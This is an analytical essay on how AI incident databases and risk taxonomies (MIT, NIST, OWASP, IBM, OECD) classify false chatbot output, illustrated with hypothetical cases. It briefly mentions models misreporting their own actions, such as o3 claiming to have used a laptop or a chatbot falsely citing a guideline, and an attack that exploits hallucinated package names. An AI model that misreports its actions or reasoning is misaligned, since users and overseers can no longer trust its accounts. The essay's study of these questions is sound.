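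The AI Incident Database also lists "ChatGPT users" as the harmed party in *Incident 464*, which concerns ChatGPT's tendency to supply convincing references to works that did not exist. The incident is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits an ongoing defect better than an event in which a particular person lost something.

A user can also be the subject of the false output. In another incident, the AI Incident Database lists the harmed party as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. The obvious label under the AIAAIC definitions is defamation, which requires a false perception of the person, but Holmen knew the story was untrue. If he was the only reader, a careful annotator would record both potential defamation and, for any distress he felt, actual psychological harm.

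### A false answer with one reader

Information degradation fits a false story that spreads among thousands of people much better than it fits Marta's private conversation. Her €600 counts as a financial loss, and perhaps also as "benefits/entitlements loss", since the rebate came from her town. Neither entry covers the false belief itself, so if she had believed the wrong date but still applied on time, there would be no harm to record under either.

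If Marta's answer counted as a very small case of information degradation, every false answer would count too, and the words about an ecosystem would add nothing. Requiring evidence that the claim spread would exclude a case in which a million people each receive a different wrong answer and none of them passes it on, even though the public as a whole would clearly be less well informed.

This problem arises because annotators label individual incidents, while the damage may exist only in the total. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem in incident reporting, which is how to count incidents when one model's harm is spread across many people or deployments. They also quote AIAAIC's 2025 definition of an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or potentially causes harm. That definition excludes a slow decline in public knowledge, as well as a chat that stays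 private. The decline may fit better among the repository's "issues", but the chat would usually go unrecorded.

A reasonable compromise would be to use three rules:

- If one person receives a false answer, record the loss it causes under the entry for that loss.
- If the same system is likely to give the same answer to many others, add information degradation as a potential harm.
- If there is evidence that a group came to believe the claim or stopped trusting a reliable source, mark it as actual.

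The OECD's incident monitor counts false output as harm more readily. Software writes its explanations, and the OECD does not present them as its official views, but they determine what visitors see. OECD's *AI Chatbots Generate False Information, Leading to Real-World Harm* (2023) treats chatbots' false statements as harm to communities. These statements included invented cases that appeared in a court filing, which is a concrete consequence. A later entry, OECD's *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024), concerns research that found errors in most of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. It describes the harm as damage to "users' work quality and efficiency" and suggests that programmers can count as a community.

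OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which the share of false or misleading answers from leading chatbots rose from 18% to 35% in a year. The explanation again calls this harm to communities. But NewsGuard's testers asked the questions and knew which claims were false, so the test answers deceived nobody. The figures are good evidence that other users were at risk, but they do not show that any community came to believe something false, so "hazard" would be the more natural label under the OECD's definitions.

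### The argument that a false belief is a harm in itself

Most taxonomies look for harm in what follows from a false belief, such as Marta's lost €600. The argument for placing it earlier, at the belief itself, goes like this:

1. Harm is damage to a person's interests.
2. People have an interest in believing the truth about matters that concern them, and not only because true beliefs are useful.
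3. A chatbot that leads Marta to believe in a false deadline damages that interest.
4. It therefore harms her, even if she happens to apply in April and gets her rebate.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Its defenders can cite the case of a man whose friends secretly despise him but hide it so well that he loses nothing by it and his life feels no different. Most people would still not want to be in his position. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar case, a machine that gives people any experiences they like, to argue that we care about more than how life feels from the inside. These examples make it plausible that a person can be badly off just by being wrong. But they concern friendship and the shape of a whole life, and the conclusion may not extend to something as minor as being wrong about the deadline for an energy rebate.

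A second argument is based on autonomy. When Marta puts the form aside, she is making a decision about her own money without knowing the most important fact. A version of the MIT domain taxonomy on the AI Incident Database website links false beliefs to lost autonomy as well as to later harms.

This argument also explains why a false belief can be worse than ignorance. If the chatbot had said "I don't know", Marta would still not have known the date, but she would have had a reason to ring the town hall. The wrong date removed that reason, so she is worse off from the moment she believes it.

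The main objection is that an error without consequences harms nobody. Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist that a lighthouse has 199 steps when it has 197, and he soon forgets the number. If that counts as a harm, chatbots cause an enormous number of harms every day, and the injuries among them become hard to find. False beliefs can even help. Marta might have applied in time if the chatbot had told her that the deadline was 30 April.

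Incident databases give the objection some support. Atherton and McGregor require an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and falsehood alone does not meet that test. Pownall and Kanayama say a security breach can lead to harm but is not inherently harmful, and the same could be true of a false belief.

One reply is that harm doesn't need a material effect. CSET's definition of intangible harm includes harm without "any material or physical effect". So a taxonomy can count false beliefs as harms, but this definition gives no reason why it should.

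Another reply is that the lighthouse error is a harm, but a tiny one, and that a severity scale can keep it from crowding out more serious harms. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database in 13 categories, including "Epistemic Harm", which roughly means harm to knowledge. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, but "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale therefore puts a trivial harm and no harm at the same level, so it does not settle whether the lighthouse error is a harm.

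A defender of the argument can say that the helpful false deadline served Marta's interest in money but damaged her interest in the truth. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept step 2.

The objection seems right about the lighthouse but weaker about Marta, who asked because she intended to act on the answer. A taxonomy could count a false belief as a harm when the person intends to act on it, and treat other false beliefs as faults in the output. People who reject step 2 could accept the same rule on the grounds that Marta's belief is a near miss.

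### Careless speech and damage that adds up

The remaining reply is that small errors matter because there are so many of them. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" for responses that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They expect these subtle errors to "cumulatively degrade and homogenize knowledge over time", with long-term risks to science, education and the shared truths that democratic societies depend on.

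How easily readers can notice an error matters to the argument. The OECD's 2024 entry also mentions that Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. Most readers would notice that this advice was wrong, but few would notice a slightly wrong date or a reference to a real journal that does not support the claim.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and 1% of them contain a subtle error, which makes 100,000 errors a day. If readers repeat one in fifty of these in an email, an essay or a report, 2,000 false statements enter circulation each day, or 730,000 a year, probably without any of them making the news.

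"Homogenize" also refers to the risk that people who rely on the same chatbot may share the same mistake. If a thousand pupils get the same wrong answer from it, their agreement will look like confirmation. If they used fifty different books, the books would contain different mistakes, and pupils who compared notes might discover some of them.

This argument differs from the one about false belief, and a reader can accept either without the other. One car's exhaust may hurt nobody while the exhaust of a million cars makes people ill. Similarly, each careless answer could be harmless on its own and still contribute to a serious harm. The careless speech argument is therefore a reason to reject the claim that small errors don't matter, but it does not show that the tourist's belief about the lighthouse harmed him.

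*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* calls careless speech a type of harm but describes most of its damage as a risk. To show that the damage has occurred, researchers would need to compare what people read from a model with what they would otherwise have read. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but 3% of the web pages its users would otherwise have read are wrong, those users may end up better informed despite the careless speech. They could still be harmed by homogenisation, because everyone would get the same wrong answers. Researchers could in principle measure both effects, and the results would probably vary by subject and model.

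Incident records don't show this kind of damage well. MIT's tracker rates incidents one at a time and explicitly excludes diffuse harms that build up over many events. Its category for epistemic harm can cover a single damaging falsehood, but not the slow decline that worries Wachter and colleagues.

They propose that companies that provide language models should have a legal duty to reduce careless speech, whether or not incidents have been found. According to The Royal Society's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, existing legal duties to tell the truth often do not apply to the private sector, and they cover platforms or people but not hybrids such as chatbots. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Wachter says current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

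A duty to tell the truth requires someone to decide what is true, and a company that decided this alone would gain a great deal of power over public knowledge. Wachter and colleagues want open and democratic processes to decide instead, with transparency from the companies and involvement from the public. Such processes could settle the maximum dose of paracetamol more easily than a disputed episode in a country's history, on which the public may be divided.

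## When false output is filed under misinformation

Wachter and colleagues coined "careless speech" for false statements that nobody intends. Several widely used lists of AI risks put such statements under "misinformation", an older word that also covers rumours and false news. Marta's wrong deadline and Ruth's eight grams of paracetamol both fit there, but each list's makers still have to decide whether propaganda, bad summaries and misleading explanations do too.

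### Misinformation without a malicious user

Google DeepMind's taxonomy with six risk areas is the starting point for much of this usage. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) built it from workshops among DeepMind researchers and a literature review, and their *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* lists 21 risks. The third area, "Misinformation Harms", covers "false, misleading, nonsensical or poor quality information, without malicious intent of the user". It contains two risks:

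- **Spreading false or misleading information.** The damage is to what people believe. A false belief can threaten a person's autonomy, harden an unfounded opinion and, on a large scale, weaken trust in shared information.
- **Causing material harm through false or poor information.** A user takes a wrong dose, or breaks the law without meaning to because the model gave bad legal advice.

If Marta believes the wrong date but happens to apply in April, only the first risk has occurred. If she loses the €600, the second has too.

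The misinformation area covers more than false statements. As evidence for the second risk, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which doctors presented an invented patient to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. When the patient asked whether to kill themselves, the chatbot answered, "I think you should". That answer is dangerous advice, not a false statement of fact. The area also includes majority opinions that a model presents as the truth.

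Weidinger and colleagues attribute false output to training models to predict likely text, and argue that removing falsehoods from the training data would not be enough. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" differ very little for a system that learns word patterns, and whether "Obama is US president" is true depends on the year. They suggest that models with no link to anything outside language might therefore face a theoretical limit. Today's models handle both examples easily, and many can look up who is president, but they still produce false statements.

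The condition about intent concerns the user. If someone asks a model for fake news to mislead voters, Weidinger and colleagues class the result as disinformation, under "Malicious Uses". If a chatbot learns to deceive people for its own objective, they class that under human-computer interaction, as a risk they expected but had not yet observed. The pre-release o3 model's claim to have used a laptop is a borderline case. It fits the definition of misinformation harms because the users were not malicious, but if researchers found that the model had lied, it would fit better under human-computer interaction.

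### Subdomain 3.1 of the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues used this taxonomy as the first draft of their own domain taxonomy because it was among the most cited and comprehensive they had found. They sorted risks from other documents into its categories and changed the categories when risks did not fit, most often system failures, security weaknesses, and problems of competition and governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and misinformation is still the third domain.

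Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". The definition adds that this can give users inaccurate beliefs, undermine their autonomy and lead to physical, emotional or material harm. These effects only have to be possible, so Marta's wrong date belongs in 3.1 once the chatbot writes it, even if none of them occurs. The AIAAIC entry for information degradation requires an actual effect on people and on the information ecosystem.

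The MIT definition also changes whose intention matters. Its word "inadvertently" describes the AI system, while the 2022 definition by Weidinger and colleagues excludes malicious users. A model that knowingly gave a false answer to an innocent user would meet the 2022 definition but probably not the MIT one.

The second subdomain, 3.2, covers "pollution" of the information ecosystem. Its definition focuses on highly personalised misinformation that shows people only what matches their existing beliefs, so that society loses its shared sense of reality.

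The MIT AI Risk Repository held about 770 risks from 43 documents in its first version, in August 2024, and now holds 1,725 from 74, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery and colleagues could assign 1,506 of these risks to a domain. About 3% of those, or roughly 45 entries, are in subdomain 3.1, and they come from 37% of the documents. Misinformation as a whole has 5% of the risks, the smallest share of any domain.

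That share is small partly because lists divide some risks into more entries than others. A document with one entry for hallucination and eight for different ways of losing control of AI adds one risk to the misinformation domain and eight to the system safety domain. The share of documents is therefore a better guide to how many list-makers consider false output a risk, but it is still too low because some of them describe the problem in other terms. For example, the 2025 International AI Safety Report discusses hallucination as a problem of reliability, and the repository records an entry from it under subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", but none under misinformation.

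### Where entries about hallucination land

A 2024 survey in the repository, by Wang and colleagues on responsible language models, lists hallucination as an inherent risk, alongside privacy leakage and value misalignment. Slattery and colleagues' table of the subdomains each document covers lists this survey only under toxic content, security attacks, false or misleading information (subdomain 3.1), and AI that pursues its own goals. Hallucination clearly belongs in subdomain 3.1.

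NIST's entry for "confabulation" is almost certainly under 3.1 as well. But the AIAAIC taxonomy has an entry under 3.2 and none under 3.1, probably because the coders treated information degradation as pollution of the information ecosystem. Someone who searches only 3.1 for the repository's entries on hallucination will miss it.

Other versions of Ruth's case belong elsewhere in the taxonomy. The assignments below follow the published definitions.

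| What happens | Most natural subdomain |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives Ruth the wrong dose by mistake | 3.1 False or misleading information |
| A group uses AI to flood health forums with posts saying that eight grams is safe | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
| A shop owner sets up the chatbot to recommend large doses so that he sells more tablets | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
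| Ruth stops asking pharmacists because she trusts the chatbot more | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| The model deceives Ruth in pursuit of a goal of its own | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| Nobody can find out why the chatbot settled on eight grams | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability |

Even the first row is debatable, because the longer description of subdomain 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", includes "hazardous or misleading high-risk advice". It is safer to record the subdomain names along with these codes, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* website numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, while the published paper reverses the two numbers.

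The source documents separate honest error from disinformation fairly clearly, attributing 87% of the risks in 3.1 to an AI system and 72% of those in 4.1 to humans. Separating false information from opaque reasoning is harder. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot how it arrived at eight grams, and it says it consulted a national guideline when it didn't. The reply is false information, so 3.1 applies. If the chatbot instead lists only true facts but leaves out whatever decided its answer, as many of the models in Young's experiment did, there may be no false statement to classify. Ruth's problem is then that she can't see how the system reached its answer, which is the subject of 7.4. A single label for "unfaithful reasoning" would have to cover both cases.

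### NIST separates the output from the information supply

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists twelve risks, two of which concern false content.

Confabulation is the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. Information integrity is about how easily people can now produce and spread content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction", or that they could use in large-scale misinformation and disinformation campaigns.

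Only NIST's category of confabulation explicitly covers output that is unfaithful to a source. It includes outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input" and outputs that contradict what the model said earlier in the same context. NIST's examples include a confabulated summary of patient records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. NIST also counts invented logic or citations that a model offers to justify an answer, so the chatbot's false claim to have consulted a guideline would be a confabulation.

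The word "confidently" narrows the category of confabulation. The false statement "The deadline is 30 June" qualifies, but a strict reader would exclude "I'm not sure, but it may be 30 June", even though it is just as wrong and Marta might still act on it. The MIT definition covers both sentences.

Weidinger and colleagues and the MIT repository separate honest error from deliberate deception. NIST includes both under information integrity, which it distinguishes from confabulation mainly by scale. One wrong answer to Marta is a confabulation, but if hundreds of residents repeat the date until the whole town believes it, the town has an information integrity problem, whether the first person to post it was mistaken or malicious. NIST acknowledges that confabulations can end up circulating as misinformation.

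This difference causes trouble when someone sorts NIST's risks into the MIT domains. The repository records NIST's list under 3.1 and 4.1 but not 3.2. If information integrity is under 4.1, as seems likely, its placement reflects deliberate campaigns but not the honest mistakes that the NIST entry also covers.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and eliminate its references to misinformation. The plan named only the framework, not the profile. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile as well, it would have to rewrite the definition of information integrity but not that of confabulation, which does not contain the word "misinformation". Other organisations were still using both documents a year later. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists them among nine frameworks to which a security list published in August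 2026 maps its risks. Those mappings refer to fixed versions, so they would stay the same after a revision and are not evidence that NIST has rejected the instruction.

### From overreliance to misinformation in the OWASP list

That security list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks the main security risks for software developers. OWASP publishes a separate top ten for applications built on language models, and the entry on false output has changed with each edition.

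In the 2023 edition, OWASP's *LLM09* entry was titled "Overreliance". It described a model producing erroneous content in an authoritative manner, which it called "hallucination or confabulation". The danger arose when people or systems trusted that content without checking it. The entry listed misinformation only as a possible result, along with security breaches, legal issues and damage to reputation.

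The 2025 edition reversed this order. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* treats misinformation as the risk, defines it as false or misleading information "that appears credible", and calls overreliance "a related issue" that makes the effects worse. Hallucination is now one major cause, alongside biased training data and incomplete information. The examples include an airline's chatbot that misinformed travellers and court cases invented by ChatGPT.

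In Marta's story, OWASP moved the label from her belief to the chatbot's answer. If she doubts the date and rings the town hall, there is no overreliance, so the 2023 entry hardly applies, but the 2025 entry does because the answer still looked credible. The newer version seems better for developers, who can test a chatbot's answers before release but have much less control over who will believe them.

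It may seem odd for a security organisation to list honest errors at all. One of OWASP's scenarios shows why it does:

1. Attackers ask popular coding assistants for help and note which non-existent software packages the assistants keep recommending.
2. They publish malicious packages under those names.
3. A developer follows the assistant's advice and installs one.
4. The attackers gain access to the developer's software.

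By the third step, the package exists, so the recommendation is no longer a fabrication. A checker who only looked up the name would find it and might approve the advice. Sorting by intent also has limits here, because the developer is an innocent user and the model has made an ordinary error, but the harm depends on a third person's malice. Under Weidinger and colleagues' definitions, the case could count as misinformation, because the attacker does not use the model to write the bad advice, but also as malicious use, because he deliberately exploits that advice.

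OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh after it ranked much higher in incident records than among OWASP's voters.

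The words "incomplete" and "unsupported" bring in failures that are not necessarily false, such as a summary that omits a patient's allergy. The new wording also no longer requires that anyone be misled, because false output can go straight into another program. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, warns that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports a critical flaw that does not exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. If the assistant could also change the code, it might try to fix the nonexistent flaw before anyone had read the report.

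The table compares the entries.

| Entry | What it covers | Where deliberate disinformation goes | Output unfaithful to a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation harms (Weidinger and colleagues) | False, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality output, if the user has no malicious intent | Malicious uses | Not mentioned |
| Subdomain 3.1 (Slattery and colleagues) | Incorrect or deceptive information that an AI system produces or spreads inadvertently | Subdomain 4.1 | Not mentioned |
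| Confabulation (NIST) | False content, confidently stated | Information integrity | Included |
| Information integrity (NIST) | Easier production and spread of unreliable content | The same entry | Not mentioned |
| Overreliance (OWASP, 2023) | Unchecked trust in erroneous output | No entry of its own | Not mentioned |
| Misinformation (OWASP, 2025) | False or misleading output that appears credible | No entry of its own | Partly, as "unsupported claims" |
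| Misinformation (OWASP, 2026) | Incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that could influence a person or a system | No entry of its own | Partly, as incomplete or unsupported information |

### The case for a single category

The simplest reason to file all false output under misinformation is that it misleads the reader whatever its cause. Marta might read "30 June" because the chatbot guessed, because it misread the town's leaflet, or because a prankster had put a false date on a website that it searched. In each case she believes the same thing and loses the same €600, and a call to the town hall would protect her.

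A single category also suits the evidence that people who record incidents usually have. A newspaper may report what the chatbot said and what happened next, but rarely what the model had stored or what a stranger on the internet intended. Annotators can often tell from the article that the output was false and someone believed it, but they sometimes have to guess whether it was hallucination or disinformation.

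A false statement can also move from one category to another. A chatbot may invent a quotation by accident, and a campaigner who knows it is invented may then spread it because it is useful. In a database with separate categories for these two acts, the case has to be entered twice or recorded only in part.

The 2026 OWASP definition weakens the argument about readers because it covers programs that act on false answers, and programs have no beliefs. A defender of the category could say that a false answer misdirects the person or program that receives it. That would keep both cases in one category, but the word "misinformation" would fit less well, because most people associate it with a human audience.

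### The case against it

The best reason to divide the category is that the remedies differ. Weidinger and colleagues suggest reducing unintentional errors by having models cite references, draw on a separate store of documents, or decline to answer in sensitive areas such as medicine. They recommend countering disinformation by limiting access to models, monitoring their use and detecting machine-written text. The measures against errors do little to stop a propagandist, who may even prefer a more accurate model because true details make a false story more convincing. Monitoring for malicious users would not have found the error in Marta's chatbot, because nobody was misusing it.

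Honest errors also need different fixes, depending on whether the model lacked knowledge or was unfaithful to a source. If a database labels both kinds of error "misinformation", a developer can't use it to tell which fix would help more often.

Intent matters for blame as well as for repair. A shop owner who sets up a chatbot to recommend dangerous doses deserves different treatment from a developer whose tests missed an error, even if Ruth suffers the same liver damage. But intent is hard to establish. Weidinger and colleagues note that the same text could be entertainment or part of a disinformation campaign, and that finding out which may be impractical or may invade the user's privacy. A taxonomy that classifies by intent therefore needs an option for unknown intent. Without one, annotators will probably classify doubtful cases by the newspaper's tone.

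A broad category can also hide differences in danger. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) points out that false information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one in creative writing. It proposes assessing risks separately for each use, because general taxonomies are good for mapping the field but too broad for judging a particular product. This is a reason to add information about the use, whether a taxonomy has one category of false output or five.

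Unfaithful summaries of private documents are the most awkward case. For example, a nurse asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes, and the summary gives the wrong blood group. Only the nurse reads it, but none of the definitions of misinformation in the table requires a public audience, and Weidinger and colleagues explicitly include misinforming a single person. The word's associations are the problem, because an official who sees a rise in "misinformation" is likely to think of elections and vaccines before hospital notes, and may direct funding to the wrong place.

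A summary that is true but unfaithful is harder to classify under these definitions. For example, a summary that silently corrects a document's wrong date for Google's founding contains no false statement about Google. It can still be counted as false, and so included in subdomain 3.1, because every summary implicitly claims that "the document says this". But annotators have to know to check the summary against the document. An annotator who has only the MIT definition would probably check the date, find that it is right and record nothing. NIST avoids this problem by naming divergence from the input in its account of confabulation.

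## When false output is treated as a failure that leads to harm

A taxonomy that records the failure and the harm in separate fields can avoid the word "misinformation", which is an odd name for an error such as the wrong blood group in a hospital summary. The failure mode for that error is hallucination, and the harm is bodily injury if the patient receives the wrong blood. If a doctor spots the error first, the failure mode is the same, but the record shows no harm, or only a potential one.

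### From systems that do not work to chatbots that invent

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT's release, Raji, Kumar and colleagues made an early case for studying failures in their own right. They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers debated whether AI systems were ethical but often didn't ask whether they worked. After reviewing 283 publicly reported incidents, they sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures, such as overstated capabilities.

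The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments commissioned, applies this list to general-purpose AI and warns that many apparent engineering failures may start with a misunderstanding of what a model can do. Suppose Marta's town had put a chatbot on its website because the seller said it could give all the local deadlines. The wrong date would then be partly a communication failure, although a better model might also have avoided it.

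*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. Outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed, so annotators begin with the system's goal (such as translation), which news reports nearly always reveal. They use earlier incidents with the same goal and their own expertise to infer the technology, and then the likely causes of the failure. They mark each label "known" or "potential".

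Pittaras and McGregor recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes each for the first 41 incidents, and marked just over half of all their labels as only "potential". Marking guesses is good practice, but annotators who consult earlier labels may repeat earlier mistakes, so incidents that share a "potential" cause are not independent evidence for it.

### Hallucination in 499 incidents

Li and colleagues adapted the list by Raji and colleagues to generative AI. They split "implementation failures" into three failure modes, including hallucination, and added failures that arise from how people use a system. They then searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

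Two researchers trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms from their list of 41, and every failure mode that applied. They sorted the 14 failure modes into four categories.

| Where the failure arises | Incidents | Failure modes |
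|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |
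| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Hallucination contributed to 11% of the incidents and malicious use to 40%. Hallucination's share would be higher for chatbots alone, because the dataset includes many fake images, videos and voices. Text systems accounted for 219 incidents, so hallucination contributed to at most 26% of those.

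The harm field has its own category for false information, with 84 entries:

- propagating misconceptions or false beliefs (68);
- pollution of the information ecosystem (10);
- erosion of trust in public information (6).

The 56 hallucinations account for only some of these 84 harms. A hallucination can lead to a different harm, such as a financial loss, and a person can spread false beliefs using a model that did exactly what they asked. For example, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the US stock market. Li and colleagues cite it among cases of malicious use that led to political and economic harm. Adding 84 and 56 to estimate the amount of false output would count some incidents twice and miss others.

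In Marta's case, the two fields would record a hallucination and a financial loss, but not her decision to rely on the date without checking it. Li and colleagues define failure modes broadly enough to include user errors, but their "improper use" covers only cases where the user fails to review the output properly in a task that requires professional training or falls under industry standards. It would cover a nurse who passed on the chatbot's dose of paracetamol without checking it, but not Ruth, who asked about her own back pain.

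### Why invented court cases get two failure labels

Incidents in which someone presented AI-generated falsehoods to a court were labeled both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the model invented the material and the person who filed it did not check it. Li and colleagues conclude that the harm required both failures.

The harm from these filings falls under human rights and civil liberties, a category that consists almost entirely of "erosion of due process". A search of the misinformation category could therefore miss them, although they are among the best-known examples of hallucination. They are easy to find by searching the failure field.

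Recording both failures also shows two places to intervene. Jiao and colleagues allow only one primary failure mode per incident, so an annotator following their rule would have to choose between the model's failure and the lawyer's. Li and colleagues use the double label to argue for basic AI literacy, citing a Canadian lawyer who said she had not known that ChatGPT could hallucinate. That remedy is useful but limited, because a lawyer's check protects only the filing being checked. Making the model more accurate protects everyone who uses it, including people with no training.

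An annotator can check whether a case was hallucinated by searching for it in a legal database. The label "improper use" also requires a view about what the user should have done. That is fairly clear for lawyers, because courts have rules about filings, but less clear for a teacher or a journalist on a deadline. A company that sells a chatbot has an interest in blaming its users.

### What the 499 incidents can and cannot show

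The incidents came from public reports, which Li and colleagues expect to overrepresent sensational events such as deepfake impersonations. They also found that hallucination was the failure mode most often associated with harm to people who used or deployed a system, while most incidents in the dataset harmed other people. News outlets are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a baker's late application for a rebate, so the 11% is probably too low an estimate of hallucination's share of the harm from generative AI.

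The dataset also can't show how often a hallucination leads to harm, because it includes only incidents of harm and not the false answers that readers noticed or ignored. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many false answers people received in total. Without that number, the 56 incidents could be one in a thousand false answers or one in a billion.

Some of the recorded harm may not have happened. When a report did not make clear whether anyone suffered, the researchers coded the worst case. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot argued for it. Nobody knew whether the decision was wrong, so the researchers treated it as wrong and assumed the user suffered significant harm. This approach is reasonable for setting priorities, but unlike the AIAAIC labels "actual" and "potential", their harm field does not separate reported harms from assumed ones.

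Li and colleagues describe their results as strictly correlative. The results can show that a failure mode and a harm often appear in the same incident, but usually not that one caused the other. The conclusion about the court filings is an exception because it rests on the details of those cases rather than on the totals.

Their definition of hallucination is narrower than many in the research literature. It covers presenting "false, misleading, or inaccurate claims as if they were facts" and does not mention a source. An annotator would probably not apply it to a summary that corrects an error in its source without saying so. Such a summary might count as a "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that do not meet users' expectations, but the examples for that label are gibberish and parroting. The 56 cases are therefore a count of untrue output and are no basis for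 estimating how often unfaithful summaries do harm.

Even the name of the harm category varies, from "Misinformation" in the taxonomy diagram to "Informational" in the results charts. "Informational" is the better name, because people can lose trust in accurate information without believing anything false. A program that merges the data by category name could treat the two names as separate categories.

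### IBM's Risk Atlas and the robustness label

IBM calls the entries in its *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) "risks" but sorts them by where they originate, so its entry for hallucination works much like a failure mode. The four groups are input, inference, output and non-technical risks, each with subdivisions such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. Hallucination is an output risk under "robustness".

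Hallucination is the only output risk under robustness in IBM's online list, the *AI risk atlas* (2025). The robustness risks in the other groups are mostly attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. Hallucination doesn't need an attacker. For example, Marta's chatbot gave the wrong date when asked an ordinary question. Other faults that people might call hallucination have entries elsewhere. The matches below are based on the names of IBM's risks.

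| Example | Closest IBM risk | Subdivision |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives Marta the wrong deadline | Hallucination | Robustness |
| It gives the right deadline but credits the wrong document | Unreliable source attribution | Explainability |
| It tells Ruth the right dose but leaves out a warning that applies to her | Incomplete advice | Value alignment |
| A nurse accepts a wrong dose because she trusts the chatbot | Over- or under-reliance | Value alignment |
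| A group uses the model to write false posts about medicines | Spreading disinformation | Misuse |

IBM has changed its definition of hallucination. An earlier version of its *Hallucination risk for AI* defined it as the "generation of factually inaccurate or untruthful content". The later version (2025) describes the content as inaccurate "with respect to the model's training data or input", and IBM adds that people also call this a lack of faithfulness or groundedness.

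The new wording covers summaries that misreport a document, which the definition by Li and colleagues leaves out. But IBM's definition treats factual inaccuracy and lack of faithfulness as the same thing. Read literally, it does not cover an answer that repeats an error in its source, because the answer agrees with the input. A company that relied on the definition could check its chatbot against an outdated price list and find no hallucinations, even though the chatbot was giving customers wrong prices.

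IBM's *Function calling hallucination risk for AI* (2025) also extends the word "hallucination" to actions, covering AI agents that call the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong details. If Marta asked an agent to submit her form and it entered someone else's bank account number, the error would fit this entry even if the agent never told her anything false. The error is that the action doesn't match her request, which makes it closer to a failure of faithfulness than of factuality.

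According to Bagehorn and colleagues, companies go through the atlas before they deploy a system, decide which risks apply to the planned use, and choose software, human oversight or both to control them. They can also document the risks that do not apply. Knowing where in the system a problem arises helps with this work. Regulators, however, mostly organise their rules by the kind of harm, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which an AI audit project published, notes that this makes IBM's atlas harder to match to legal requirements. A company that has recorded "hallucination, robustness" still has to work out what harm, if any, could result, such as injury or financial loss.

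### What Reddit users complain about

Incident databases and company lists both depend on what journalists and experts notice. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, started from users' complaints instead. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, build a taxonomy from them:

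1. The model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or worries about it.
2. It summarised each post and extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks".
3. It merged similar concepts in batches, which reduced 1.6 million of them to about 43,000.
4. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
5. It assigned each post to every category that clearly applied.

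The researchers gave the model no existing taxonomy to copy, but they told it to make two levels, with two to eight subcategories under each category. The structure of the result therefore reflects these instructions as well as the posts. When the researchers checked 100 posts, 70% of those the model had selected concerned AI harm. They accepted this error rate to miss as few unusual complaints as possible.

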